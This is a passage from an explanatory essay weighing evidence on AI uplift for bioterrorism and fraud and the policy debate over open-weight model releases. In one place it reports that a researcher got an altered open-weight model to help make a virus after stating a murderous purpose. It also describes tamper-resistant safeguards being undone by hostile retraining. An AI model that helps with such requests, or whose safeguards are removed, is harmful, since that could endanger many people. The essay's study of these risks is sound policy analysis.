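The Active Site trial partly tests CivAI's claim that AI caused the increase in capable people. Novices with AI did not complete the core tasks more often than those with only the internet. For a typical task, the plausible range reached at most a 2.6-fold increase in success, well below CivAI's sevenfold rise in capable people. Neil Sahota, an AI adviser to the United Nations, told Gross that AI had turned bioengineering into something "an ambitious high school student could do" with some of the right tools. Most of the trial's participants were university students, and about 95 per cent of those with AI did not finish the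 core tasks.

CivAI could still be right about the increase in risk. The Massachusetts trial did not test people with partial training, who may gain more than novices. It also was not designed to measure models' fluency in more languages, which Lucas Hansen of CivAI considers very important.

The number of capable people also depends on how "capable" is defined. In the trial, 6.6 per cent of the novices without AI completed the core tasks. At that rate, a million similar students would include 66,000 who could complete them, more than twice CivAI's figure for the whole world in 2022. The trial was easier than a real attempt, and CivAI presumably uses a stricter definition, but it does not specify whether a capable person must also be able to obtain the equipment and avoid the police.

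Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, accounts for these obstacles explicitly. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five who try to cause an epidemic, which he defines as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. He starts with the number of people who have the education and money, then estimates what share could make a virus in a laboratory, could overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, and would try in a given year. Finally, he estimates the chance that an attack causes an epidemic and how many people would die.

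Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people (range 23,000 to 405,000) are capable without substantial help from AI. If AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory and also gave competent help with planning, the number would rise to about 981,000. The AI models in the Active Site trial seem to have fallen short of the 10 per cent threshold, since the top of the confidence interval was about 7 percentage points, though the tasks and participants differed.

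These numbers are similar to CivAI's, but Righetti's assumptions about intent differ greatly. He assumes that 0.3 in a million biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience would attempt an attack in a given year, and an even smaller share of people with less training. CivAI's share is ten in a million. Applied to CivAI's 200,000 people, Righetti's highest rate gives 0.06 attackers a year, or one about every 17 years. If CivAI meant a lifetime share, that would explain part of the gap.

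Righetti concludes that AI of this kind would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, with a range of 0.15 to 13 per cent for the higher figure. Eleven reviewers gave typical estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent for the same two figures, but they had read his analysis, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Righetti's estimate is more useful than CivAI's because readers can see each assumption and replace it, but the share of people who would try is still mostly guesswork.

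### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

Fraud is common enough to measure. Singapore's police record tens of thousands of scams a year, and if scams occur independently, chance alone would rarely change such a total by more than 1 or 2 per cent. The police can therefore detect a real change within a year, even if they can't tell whether AI caused it. A bank can introduce a new check on transfers, see whether losses fall, and try something else if they don't.

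A rare catastrophe gives no such feedback. Suppose AI has raised the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1 per cent, as in Righetti's scenario. The chance of 20 years without an epidemic would be 97 per cent at the lower risk and 82 per cent at the higher one, so 20 such years would do little to show which was correct. Ruling out the higher risk with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 years without an epidemic.

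The average harm could still be large. Righetti equates the increase to 12,000 extra deaths a year, but this averages many years with no deaths and a very few with perhaps millions, so a typical year would look equally safe whether or not the risk had risen.

Researchers have to fill the gap with expert judgement, which is hard to check. Righetti describes a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. They could not have been proved wrong whether or not an attack happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, is more specific. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur, but researchers may have to wait for the attack to test them.

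Astral Codex Ten's August 2026 blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the public resists even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after one happens. This pattern is tolerable for fraud, because each loss is limited and later targets can benefit from the lesson, but an epidemic would kill people before the public learned from it.

### The dispute over releasing weights

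CivAI's August 2026 opinion article in the Wall Street Journal is titled "Unregulated Open-Weight AI Is an Invitation to Disaster". Supporters of limits argue that a mistaken release is permanent because nobody can recall the copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make this point in *Beyond the Binary*, while rejecting a simple choice between open and closed models. Safeguards designed to resist tampering would help, but they are still weak. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the best current protections withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining, each a slight adjustment to the model's weights. The Combating Terrorism Center commentary questions whether developers should release a dangerous model without robust guardrails at all.

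Few of these people want to ban open-weight models altogether. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls that "a terrible idea" but wants open and closed models to undergo the same safety reviews and would ban those that fail. To illustrate the danger, he cites Andrew Yoon, CivAI's research director, who asked an altered Chinese model for help making a virus and said the purpose was murder. The model answered, but MacCarthy does not report that anyone checked the answer. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly proposes making access to the American market conditional on safety tests. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, urges the United States to develop safer open-weight models of its own.

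Opponents of limits reply that nobody has shown open weights add much danger. Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence insufficient in 2024, and the Active Site trial has since found no clear benefit for novices. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, complains that the argument is now more about who may build, copy and distribute AI than about what it can do.

Opponents of limits also think they would do harm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people who have the weights can study a model closely, repeat earlier experiments on it and keep confidential data, such as medical records, on their own computers. Defenders can also use open-weight models to find software flaws. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), which rents out computers for running such models, adds that open weights increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. Brookings' *Why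 open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are "not inherently less secure" and that rules penalising them would favour closed systems at home and hand leadership in open models to other countries.

Many opponents prefer controls at a later point, where they work whichever model the criminal used. A bank that verifies a large transfer can stop a fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier to biological attacks and that stronger interventions might come later in the process. Screening DNA orders is one such intervention, and it has support on both sides. Rasmussen thinks Esvelt overstates the threat, but she favours screening, and Esvelt helped develop a screening system. The Belfer Center warns, however, that physical barriers to biological misuse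 are weakening, partly because some suppliers do not screen orders.

### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree about how much an open-weight model adds to what a person could get elsewhere. Researchers could test this by giving three groups a search engine, then also giving the second group a hosted model with its normal safeguards and the third an altered open-weight model. Comparing the second and third groups would measure how much removing the safeguards adds. The Active Site trial could not measure this, because the companies had switched off their biology filters.

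They also disagree, though less openly, about how many capable people would attack. Righetti notes that national security agencies may have private data on this, which they could perhaps share in summary. The proportion could also change. Hansen told Gross he fears that nihilists who now choose mass shootings might imitate the first modern biological attack. If he is right, one successful attack could make every earlier estimate of that proportion too low.

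People also disagree about whether a ban would keep a dangerous model from criminals. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them through large cloud companies, which American law can reach. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a release, but only at the right chokepoints.

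How much restrictions would reduce the risk probably depends on the size of the model. A government has some hope of controlling a model that needs a room full of specialised computers, but much less of controlling one that runs on a laptop. Small models were enough for the Braunschweig phishing emails, so restrictions on the largest releases would do little to prevent fraud, even if they reduced the risk from weapons.

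The case for relying on later controls, such as screening DNA orders, instead of limiting models depends on how well those controls work. Governments could test this by sending harmless orders to DNA suppliers and publishing the share that the suppliers stopped. The argument for leaving the models alone would be stronger if suppliers stopped most of the orders. Many missed orders would show that screening was not yet ready to replace limits on models.

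Finally, the two sides disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. In cybersecurity, open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, but this helps defenders only if they use the time to fix the flaws that the closed models find. Researchers can check whether they do by counting how many of those flaws are still unfixed when an open-weight model becomes able to exploit them.
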